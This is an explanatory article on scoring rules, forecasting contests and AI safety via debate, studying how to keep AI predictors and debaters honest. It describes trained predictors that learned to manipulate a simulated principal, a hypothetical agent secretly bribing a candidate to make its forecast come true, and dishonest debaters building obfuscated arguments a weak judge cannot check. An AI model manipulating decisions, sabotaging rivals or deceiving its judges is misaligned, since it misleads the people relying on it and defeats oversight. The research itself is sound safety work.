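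The theorem guarantees less about the actions the principal does not take. Predictions about them do not affect the reward, so a predictor has no reason to lie about them and no direct reason to be honest. There is still a limit to how wrong these predictions can be. In the example, under the log score, if A rates action 2 below about 8%, B can score better than A by rating it slightly above 50%. The principal then takes action 2, and B's error is penalized less than A's. Any rating of action 2 between about 8% and 50% can persist in equilibrium, although the true figure is 25%. Under the Brier score, which penalizes extreme errors less, even a rating of zero can persist.

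A principal may also find it hard to stay optimistic when two predictors disagree, because doing so means ignoring half of what they report. Hudson proved that averaging the two predictions works as well, for any principal whose preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected utility theory. With three or more predictors, averaging gives the same guarantee only if predictors can change their reports together, because otherwise a group that understates the value of the best action can outweigh any single predictor who tries to correct it.

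### Uniqueness, search and random choice

Hudson also proved a converse. If a symmetric scoring rule gives these guarantees, and if reporting honestly about whichever action the principal takes is strictly best, then the rule must subtract the average of the rivals' scores from the predictor's own. The original theorem statement lacked the honesty condition. Without it, a designer could construct a counterexample by changing the zero-sum rule's scores in situations that never arise in equilibrium.

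The published version builds the condition into its definitions. It also allows an extra reward that depends only on the rivals' reports. This doesn't change any predictor's own incentives, but the rewards may no longer add up to a fixed amount. Hudson concludes from the theorem that honest conditional prediction is unlikely to appear by accident, and that developers would have to build it in.

Conditional predictions remove a forecaster's influence only to the extent that the principal fully describes the actions. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for predictions about restaurants but not about dishes, so a predictor might still affect the choice of dish. Describing every option in detail could produce a vast list, but the principal can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half, asking what would happen if the search continued in each half, and keeping the better one. A list of 1,000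 actions needs ten such comparisons. The principal can shorten the search by asking one predictor which action the principal will end up taking, then comparing that action with all the others together.

Some principals will want accurate predictions about actions they do not take, for instance to train another system. If the principal always took an action on which the predictors disagreed, honesty about every action would be strictly best for them, but any noise in the reports would make the choice arbitrary. Choosing at random is more robust to noise. With two predictors, the principal needs to randomise only among actions that would be acceptable if the truth were known, so it never has to risk a disastrous one. Under some conditions on how the principal randomises, both predictors are honest about every action that has a chance of being chosen.

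### Training predictors against their own copies

Hudson tested the main result in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences combined the predictions optimistically, then chose an action at random, with higher probability for actions with higher expected utility. Hudson trained the predictor on the log score with an algorithm that, unlike ordinary training, accounted for how each change in a prediction would alter the principal's choice. This gave the predictor a direct way to learn manipulation, so that Hudson could test whether competition would prevent it.

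One group of predictors trained alone. The others competed against themselves in one of two ways. In the "exact" version, each predictor's rival was a copy that made identical predictions, which the algorithm treated as fixed. The second version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model.

The predictors that trained alone learned to manipulate. They became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the principal's utility levelled off at about the same time. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse a prediction about an action became, the more the predictor gained by making sure the principal avoided that action. Under both forms of competition, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept rising,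 and the differences from solitary training were statistically significant.

A little algebra explains why an exact copy is enough. If D is the probability that the principal takes a given action, the predictor's expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of

D × (own score − copy's score)

A change in a prediction can alter D or the predictor's own score. The effect of altering D is multiplied by the gap between the two scores, which is zero for identical copies. The algorithm therefore gains nothing from steering the principal and can improve only by predicting better. Methods that train a language model on how far each answer's score exceeds its group's average use a similar subtraction.

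In the second experiment, Hudson began with predictors that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train it out of them. Competition with an exact copy worked about as well as preventing the algorithm from seeing how predictions affect the principal's choice, as the algebra suggests. Competition between dropout copies removed the manipulation faster and more completely, and the improvement over hiding that effect was statistically significant. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because the more accurate copy gains if the principal takes the disputed action, which brings neglected actions back into consideration.

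The results held up when Hudson used averaging instead of optimism, the Brier score instead of the log score, and more than two copies. They support the theory in a setting designed to resemble it. In the main experiments, the simulated principal gave every action some chance of selection, which encourages honesty about all of them. In one check, Hudson restricted the choice to actions with above-median utility and found no major change. But no predictor in these experiments had to model a human decision-maker or the real world.

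### When one predictor knows more

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that both predictors have the same information. Subtracting the rival's score corrects for the difficulty of each question because the question is exactly as hard for an equally informed rival as it is for the predictor. If the rival lacks that information, its score is a poor measure of how hard the question is for the predictor.

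Suppose that B knows nothing and gives every outcome a probability of 0.5, and that the principal averages the two reports. B's log score is then −0.693 whatever happens. If A is honest, the averages are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.375 for action 2, so the principal takes action 1 and A's relative reward is zero. If A instead rates action 1 at 0.2, the average for action 1 falls to 0.35. The principal then takes action 2, and A earns −0.562 + 0.693, or 0.131. A single predictor gains exactly as much from the same lie, because subtracting B's constant score changes A's reward by the same amount whether or not A lies. An optimistic principal would not solve the problem of B's ignorance either, because it would believe any overestimate that B happened to make.

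More generally, A can gain by steering the principal towards whatever B is worst at predicting. Two predictors of similar ability would have less room to do this. They might also find it too much trouble to work out where their advantage lies, but this isn't guaranteed.

Two copies of one model share the same information, so self-play is the natural way to apply the rule, provided that the copies do not cooperate. The dropout experiments suggest that small differences between predictors are harmless, but they tested only random differences between copies of one model, so neither copy had a lasting advantage that it could learn to exploit.

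Private information creates a subtler difficulty, even when neither predictor is better informed overall. The principal checks a prediction only after choosing the action, and the choice partly reveals what the other predictor reported. Predictor A therefore scores best by reporting how likely the outcome is given that the principal takes the action, which may differ from A's current belief. If the predictors could see each other's reports and revise them repeatedly, they might converge on the forecast that their combined information supports. A proof would have to rule out misleading a rival early to benefit from its mistakes later. Hudson's published paper leaves the problem open, and *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) still assumes that both predictors hold the same beliefs.

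### Predictors that can act

In the theorem, a predictor can influence the world only through the principal's choice. A system that can also send messages, spend money or run code has other ways to make its forecasts come true, and relative reward can strengthen its incentive to use them.

Suppose Bob has an 80% chance of winning an election and Alice has a 20% chance. A secretly bribes Bob to withdraw and forecasts a 99% chance that Alice will win, while B, unaware of the bribe, forecasts 20%. If A's reward were its own log score, the bribe would raise it from an expected −0.500 to −0.010, a gain of 0.49. Under the joint rule, the bribe raises A's reward from zero to 1.60, a gain more than three times as large, because A is also rewarded for B's mistake.

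Here A sabotages B's forecast by changing the outcome. If B learned of the bribe before reporting, both would forecast Alice's victory and A would gain nothing. The incentive to change the world therefore cancels only when both predictors can foresee the change. Hudson's rule suits a system that only makes forecasts, but gives much weaker protection with an agent that has tools and can act without its rival knowing.

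### Separating the recommendation from the forecast

Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a simpler arrangement, which also uses two systems but does not compare them. One system recommends an action and receives a reward in proportion to how good the outcome is. The other forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one 0. The recommender expects 0.5 from action 1 and 0.25 from action 2, so it recommends action 1. The forecaster cannot influence that choice, so it does best by reporting 0.5. Neither system has to know what the other knows, so this arrangement avoids the joint rule's information problem.

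The recommender is rewarded by a decision scoring rule, which ties a predictor's reward to how well the principal does. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied such rules in 2020. Hudson objects that the principal must put a value on outcomes, which is one of the hardest parts of making AI safe. A principal who could write down the right values in advance could train a system on them directly. If the principal instead judges the outcome afterwards, the recommender may prefer actions that change the principal's values or corrupt the judgement, for example through bribes or threats. Under the joint rule, the principal only has to choose between forecasts, and the scores depend only on which outcome occurred.

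Oesterheld answers that the principal only needs to judge the single outcome that happened, and does not need a complete set of values in advance. Under the joint rule, the principal has to compare whole probability distributions over everything that might happen, which may be harder. Realistic distributions would be enormous, and a predictor might find ways to make one look better than it is. He grants that the joint rule has one clear advantage, since it also works for principals whose preferences do not follow expected utility theory.

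Neither method is better in every case. If an outcome could compromise the person who judges it, there is a strong reason for that person to decide beforehand, based on forecasts. If people can recognise a good result but cannot understand a long forecast, or if the available predictors know very different things, separating the two jobs looks safer.

Boeken and colleagues showed that a single predictor can sometimes do both jobs. The principal rewards it according to how good the outcome is, and adds a proper score so small that improving it could never make up for a worse action. In the example, the two actions differ by 0.25 in expected value. If the added score is 0.2 times a Brier score shifted to run from 0 to 1, an honest predictor expects 0.5 + 0.15, or 0.65. A predictor that steers the principal to action 2 expects only 0.25 + 0.1625, or about 0.41. The principal must know in advance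 that the gap in expected value between any two actions is larger than the added score, and must still put a value on outcomes.

Their other method resembles Hudson's more closely, because it also removes the reward for predictability. It estimates the unavoidable part of the score, q(1 − q) in the Brier case, from repeated observations and penalises only the predictor's own error. It needs no rival, but the principal has to observe at least two outcomes of each action taken, all under the same forecast. A predictor that understates action 1 and is accurate about action 2 has no measurable error, so it neither gains nor loses by misleading the principal. The joint rule closes this gap, because a rival would earn 0.223 for correcting the forecast.

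### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

A principal who receives honest forecasts can still decide badly if they ask about the wrong outcomes. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov use two competing agents to find a list of outcomes that is short but detailed enough for the decision.

In their example, a principal must either keep an old software system or install a new one, and values the four possible results as follows.

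| Result | Value | Chance with old system | Chance with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

A principal who sees all four results calculates an expected value of 7.60 for the old system and 7.45 for the new one, and so keeps the old one. Merging the two successes into one category does not change the decision. Merging the two failures as well hides that the new system's failures are mostly major. If the principal values each merged category at the average of its members, the new system appears better, by 7.75 to 7.40.

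A single agent has no general incentive to avoid such omissions. Sometimes the right answer is that no distinctions matter, so this answer has to earn the top score. But then the agent can give it every time, and the principal cannot tell when something important is missing.

The researchers' "second opinion" mechanism lets one agent propose categories and another split them further. The proposer earns more for simpler categories. If the second agent's split changes the principal's decision, the proposer makes a large payment to the second agent. If it doesn't, the second agent loses a little for adding needless detail. In equilibrium, the proposer offers the simplest categories for which no further split would change the decision, and the second agent leaves them alone. A proposer that merged the two failures would lose heavily when the second agent separated them.

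Hudson and colleagues applied the mechanism to two tasks. In a simple demonstration, models learned to reveal only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen so that a judge could still identify it. In a more practical test, language models proposed small sets of unit tests that let a weaker judge decide which of two pieces of code was better. The rewards are zero-sum here too, but only as a precaution against collusion, since the incentives would work without a zero-sum design. Rewarding a rival for finding an omission keeps the proposer thorough, but the rival can earn that reward only if it knows what the proposer left out.

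## Forecasting contests with a single prize

Hudson's joint rule rewards each predictor by the difference between two scores. Most forecasting contests instead add up each entrant's scores and give a prize to whoever comes first. Rewarding forecasters by rank gives them a reason to misreport even when their forecasts have no effect on events.

### One event, two rewards

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, two forecasters know this, and one of them reports 0.6. The table shows what the other can expect from reporting 0.6 or 0.9.

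| | Event happens (60%) | Event does not happen (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Brier score for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| Difference-based reward for 0.9 | 0.15 | −0.45 | −0.09 |
| Chance of a single prize for 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a single prize for 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 60% |

If the reward is the difference between the scores, a report of r loses (r − 0.6)² on average, so the honest report of 0.6 is best. If the better forecast takes the whole prize, any report above 0.6 wins whenever the event happens. Reports of 0.61 and 1 do equally well, because the margin of defeat doesn't affect the reward.

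The rival can exaggerate too. Each forecaster wants to report a slightly higher probability than the other, so in equilibrium both report 1 and each wins half the time. The organiser learns only that the event is more likely than not.

In a larger field, some forecasters do better by disagreeing with the majority. With ten equally informed forecasters, there is an equilibrium in which six report 1 and four report 0, and each has a 10% chance of winning. The average report is still 0.6, but no individual report is useful as a probability. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, for contests with any number of events. If enough forecasters share the same information, they all report 0 or 1 for every event in equilibrium, and the proportion reporting 1 for each event approaches its true probability.

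### Exaggeration

Real forecasters often care about their accuracy as well as their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models people who receive a proper score and also value beating a rival. It finds that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

A simplified case shows by how much. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and receives a Brier score plus a bonus B for beating a rival. Whatever the outcome, the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster's best report is then

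r = p + B(2p − 1)/2

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With a bonus of 0.5, someone who believes 0.6 reports 0.65, and someone who believes 0.8 reports 0.95. Only a forecaster who believes 0.5 has no reason to exaggerate.

Lichtendahl and Winkler note that this exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision-maker can correct for it, but has to know how much the forecasters care about winning and what they expect from their rivals.

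Sometimes an accurate forecaster cannot win without exaggerating. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a 50% chance, for which Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice never wins, even though only her forecast is correct. By reporting 0 or 1, she would win half the time. If each forecaster instead received their own Brier score minus the average of the other two, Alice would gain 0.16 on average by reporting honestly.

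Contestants do behave this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, run by the data-science platform Kaggle. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that he modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Forecasters can also gamble in contests with many questions if the answers depend on the same uncertain fact. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of questions that depend on which party wins an election. An honest forecaster averages over both possibilities, whereas someone trying to come first can answer every question as if one party were certain to win. Language models could do the same in forecasting benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they do, partly because their answers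 to related questions are not very consistent.

### When luck beats accuracy

A single prize can go to a less accurate forecaster even if everyone reports honestly. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, upwards or downwards at random. That amount rose evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

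This did not appear in comparisons between two contestants. In the same model, a contestant whose typical error was 5 percentage points smaller than another's won about three times in four.

The paradox is easiest to see if every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster reports 0.5 each time and finishes with a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected total of 26, but the total varies and is lower than the perfect forecaster's about 15% of the time. Against ten such contestants, the perfect forecaster would come first only about one time in five. Small errors add little to the expected total, because the penalty depends on their square, but they give each contestant a separate chance of a lucky score. The most accurate contestants all make nearly the same predictions, so together they have little more chance of winning than one of them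 would have alone.

The effect is strongest when some contestants are nearly perfect. When Aldous shifted the range of errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, accurate contestants won more often than inaccurate ones, though the very best still won less often than one might expect. The model also assumes that people err independently, while real forecasters rely on much the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. Some forecasters in actual tournaments have also shown lasting skill. In one series, the organisers put each year's top performers into elite teams, which stayed accurate across hundreds of later questions.

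### Awarding the prize by lottery

An organiser could restore honesty by paying every forecaster a difference-based reward. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed paying each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores, as Hudson's rule does. But Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single large prize attracts publicity, as Netflix's $1 million prize for predicting film ratings did, and that one payment is simpler to make than many.

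They also proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make an honest report strictly better than any other. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some different reports must do equally well.

Their solution is a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of rivals' scores)

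where the scores run from 0 to 1. With the Brier score shifted to that range, an honest forecaster in the opening example has a 50% chance of winning, and one who reports 0.9 has a 45.5% chance. The chance of winning is now a difference-based reward on a smaller scale, so honesty is best whatever the rivals report. This holds even for forecasters who dislike risk, because all they can do is make winning more or less likely.

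With two forecasters and one event, the lottery picks the more accurate forecaster at least as often as any other truthful contest that meets some mild conditions. With many forecasters, however, accuracy adds little to a forecaster's chance of winning. A perfect forecaster facing 99 rivals who are always certain and always wrong has only a 2% chance.

For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows. This guarantees honesty only if forecasters treat the events as unrelated. If they don't, the organiser can guarantee honesty by averaging the scores over all events and holding one lottery, but the 2% ceiling then still applies.

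### How many events a truthful contest needs

The event-by-event lottery adds so much luck that it takes a great many events to find a good forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues reduced the number with Multiplicative Weights, an algorithm from online learning, which studies how to choose repeatedly among advisers while finding out which ones are reliable. The algorithm adds up each forecaster's scores and draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to

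e^(η × total score)

If η is large, the top scorer almost always wins, and the incentive to exaggerate returns. If η is small, a forecaster's chance of winning changes almost in proportion to any change in their score, so they do best by maximising their expected score. Whatever rivals do, any report further than 4η from a forecaster's true belief gives a lower chance of winning than some report closer to that belief.

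The next table applies the paper's formulas to contests with 100 and 442 forecasters. It shows how many events are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of picking a near-best forecaster, meaning one whose mean squared error from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Contest | Honesty | Events for 100 forecasters | Events for 442 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score wins | Assumed | 1,520 | 1,820 |
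| One lottery per event | Exact | 444,000 | 2.3 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | Reports within 0.01 of beliefs | 166,000 | 196,000 |

Landgraf's contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. That many events would have been enough for the ordinary contest if everyone had been honest, but it is far too few for either alternative's guarantee to apply.

These numbers of events are sufficient, but a real contest may need fewer. The number the lottery needs must still grow slightly faster than the number of forecasters, because in a large field some bad forecaster is likely to have a lucky run. The number Multiplicative Weights needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. The same is true of an ordinary contest with honest entrants, but Multiplicative Weights needs about a hundred times as many events.

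Keeping reports within 0.01 of beliefs requires an η of 0.0025, which makes the winner of a short contest almost random. Over 100 questions, a perfect forecaster would have only a 56% chance of beating a single rival who was certain and wrong every time.

Even these requirements assume a loose definition of "near-best". The worst contestants in Aldous's simulation had a mean squared error of 0.09, so all 300 would qualify. Tightening the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies every figure in the table by 100.

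### Scoring against the best peers

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either of these designs, and they think one important reason is that both pick winners partly at random. Their own contest, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), picks the winner by a fixed rule but does not score forecasts directly against outcomes.

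A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who forecast 6% receives a very bad score even though the forecast was good. WOMAC uses the outcomes to find the most accurate of a forecaster's peers, averages those peers' predictions for each question, and scores the forecaster by the squared distance from that average. If the peers' average is 4%, the 6% forecast scores well.

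The idea rests on a theorem about an ideal contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities. Under certain assumptions about forecasters' beliefs and errors, honesty is an equilibrium of that contest. In the opening example, a forecaster who reported 0.9 would be further from 0.6 and lose. This is consistent with the proof that fixed rules cannot guarantee honesty, because a guarantee requires honesty to be strictly best whatever the rivals report, while an equilibrium requires it to be best only when the rivals are honest too.

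Srinivasan and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that scoring against a less noisy estimate of the true probabilities gives the best forecaster a higher chance of winning with the same number of events. They did not prove that honesty is an equilibrium under WOMAC itself, which can only estimate those probabilities, or give a number of events that guarantees a good winner.

They also rescored two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. WOMAC scores on a sample of the questions predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. This suggests that WOMAC identifies skill better, but the entrants were not competing under its rules, so the data cannot show whether it would make people more honest. A forecaster who expected the best peers to share a mistake would have reason to repeat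 it. Selecting peers by their accuracy makes shared mistakes less likely but does not eliminate them.

### When ordinary contests are honest enough

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding more questions weakens the incentive to misreport, as many organisers assume, but only under some conditions.

Suppose the opening example is one of 101 events, and the difference between the two forecasters' total scores on the other 100 is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 now lowers the chance of winning the contest from 50% to about 48%. Gaining 0.15 on one event seldom changes who finishes first, and losing 0.45 changes it about three times as often. Uncertainty about the other events makes the size of each gain and loss matter again, much as a small η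 does in Multiplicative Weights.

Monroe and colleagues proved that two forecasters will report nearly honestly if each has roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's reports. Their upper bound on misreporting is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events. But more events also favor the more skilled forecaster. If one is even slightly better, the other has little chance of winning a long enough contest, and the result no longer applies.

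When there is a single prize, a forecaster who is far behind has a reason to exaggerate, just as trailing workers have a reason to take risks. One who is far ahead has a reason to hedge by reporting less extreme probabilities, however many events there are. Suppose the leader knows that each event has a 90% chance of turning out a particular way, while the rivals know nothing and report 0.5. If the leader honestly reports 0.9, they win only if more than 70% of the events turn out as expected. If they report 0.7, they need only more than 60%. With 32 events, this reduces their chance of losing from about 8 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 100,000. Hedging barely improves the leader's chance of winning, but it makes every forecast they give the organiser wrong by 0.2.

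The favourable result covers only two forecasters. With three or more strong contestants, each has to beat the best score among the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect them to exaggerate their forecasts even if they are equally skilled. They also conjecture that an ordinary contest with enough events will usually pick one of the best forecasters. If so, misreporting matters less to an organiser who wants to hire the winner than to one who wants to use the forecasts. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that fewer of them know they are far ahead or far behind.

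### Overconfidence in trained forecasters

Experiments with AI forecasters have found a similar effect in training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, a model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward is its score minus the group's average. The standard version then divides these rewards by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

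*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, this division leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores, so the reward depends only on rank. Suppose a model answers the opening question once with 0.6 and once with 0.9, and the better answer receives 1 and the other −1. The exaggerated answer, 0.9, then earns 0.2 on average, so training makes exaggeration more likely. Without the division, it earns −0.045 on average, and training favours the honest answer.

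*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO with this division made models overconfident about uncertain outcomes, while GRPO without it produced well-calibrated predictions. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, using either Brier scores or log scores as the reward, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division steadily worsened the model's Brier and log scores by pushing its probabilities too far towards certainty, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

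These answers came from a single model, so the experiments do not show how separate AI systems would behave in a contest for a prize. Removing the incentive to exaggerate also leaves much of what a model learns undetermined. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper scoring rules as GRPO rewards and found that the choice of rule was associated with differences in how the trained models forecast, even though all five rules reward honesty.

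## Debate between two systems: what the rules guarantee

The organiser of a forecasting contest can score the forecasts once the events have happened. For many other questions, such as whether a long contract was sound or whether a research plan was the best one available, no later event will settle the answer. The reward then has to come from a judge, who may know less about the subject than the competing systems do. Debate is a proposal for getting reliable verdicts from such a judge by rewarding each of two systems for winning an argument against the other.

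### The game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a game for training AI systems. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the rewards are constant-sum, and one model can learn both sides through self-play. After training, people can use the model's opening answers without holding the debates.

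The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

Many later versions give the debaters different roles. A solver proposes and defends an answer, and a critic earns a reward when the judge rejects that answer.

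### One false claim, followed to the end

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a weak judge can catch a stronger system lying. Suppose the solver is asked how many primes there are up to 100 and says 26, when the right answer is 25. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a hundred. The rules require the solver to say how many of its 26 primes fall in each half of the range. The critic then disputes the count for one half, and the solver must divide that count in the same way.

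| Range in dispute | Solver's counts for the two halves | True counts | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 and 11 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 91 |

The solver has now said that 91 is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 13, so the critic wins. Each pair of counts had to add up to the count before it, so the solver had to include the extra prime in one of the two halves, and the critic disputed that half each time. If the solver had said 25 and given correct counts throughout, the critic would have had no false count to dispute. The judge did six additions and checked one number. For a range up to a million, about 20 rounds would be enough.

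The lie fails because the solver cannot change its claims partway through the debate. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to measure how much this matters, with a search program choosing the debaters' moves. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 74.4% of the images if the liar could settle for any wrong digit, and on 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit at the start.

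Two things must go right for the critic's reward to deter a lie. The critic has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it. Call the chance of finding it f, and the chance that the judge recognises it once the critic has pointed to it r. If a lie succeeds whenever either step fails, it wins with probability

1 − f r

If the critic finds 90% of flaws (f = 0.9) and the judge recognises 90% of the flaws the critic finds (r = 0.9), a lie wins 19% of the time. A solver then does better by being honest if its honest answers win more often than that. If the critic finds only one flaw in five and r stays at 0.9, the lie wins 82% of the time. If the judge cannot recognise the flaw at all, the lie always wins, however good the critic is.

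### Exposing a flaw and cancelling a shock

Hudson's joint scoring rule protects a principal by subtracting one predictor's score from the other's. An easier question raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the principal towards it. Subtraction does not protect against a lie in a debate, because a judge's error in favour of one side stays in the difference between the scores. The error disappears only if the rival says something that makes the judge correct it.

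In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Here the relative reward gives each debater a reason to supply facts that the judge had not thought of and the opponent would leave out.

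Cancelling therefore requires a rival only as a benchmark, which can be silent. In Hudson's experiments, an exact copy of the predictor was enough. To expose a flaw, however, the rival must have information about where the flaw is, or at least a way to look for it, and the judge must be able to follow its argument.

The game has to stay adversarial so that the debaters expose each other's false statements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance. With a shared reward, the debaters could coordinate on false statements that sound consistent.

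### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The first theorem about debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, H can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one system supplies an answer x for H to check, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, the class called NP. In a debate of two statements, the solver chooses x and the critic replies with y. The solver wins if

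∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x about question q that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns may grow polynomially, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

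The judge need not even read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have the solver write down every intermediate value of a computation, while the critic points to one faulty step. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge has to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. With about a million gates that makes 23 bits: 20 to read which gate the critic means, and 3 for the gate's two inputs and its output.

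Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that the critic always knows which step is faulty. Real systems have limited computing power, and a lying debater might exploit that limit.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption for one kind of argument. The solver writes out all T steps of a computation. Some of the steps are human judgements, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. The critic reads everything and names one step, and the judge checks only that step.

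The honest side's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, so debating takes little more work than doing the task. Humans answer a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because once the whole argument is written out, a critic can find a false step by checking the steps one at a time. The rules also let the debaters and the judge cross-examine separate copies of a debater. These copies cannot communicate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

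Because people judge differently, a second theorem allows each judgement to be probabilistic. In the paper's example, a solver reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the solver wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed grows as K², where K limits how much small errors can add up. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The method saves effort only when K is much smaller than √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

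The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters could instead expand only the disputed part, as in the prime-counting debate, but there the critic had to know at each split which half was wrong.

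### Obfuscated arguments

A critic often cannot tell where an argument goes wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that the dishonest side could build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The solver argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but a critic that could always identify a false one, whatever X was, could factor the number.

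Suppose an argument has 100 steps, a single false step ruins it, and the critic can only guess which one is false. The critic then catches the lie in one debate out of a hundred. Ruling against every long argument that the critic distrusts would not help, because a true argument can also depend on 100 steps, and a dishonest critic can claim that one of them must be wrong. Having the judge check one step rarely distinguishes the two arguments, because almost every step in the false one is also correct.

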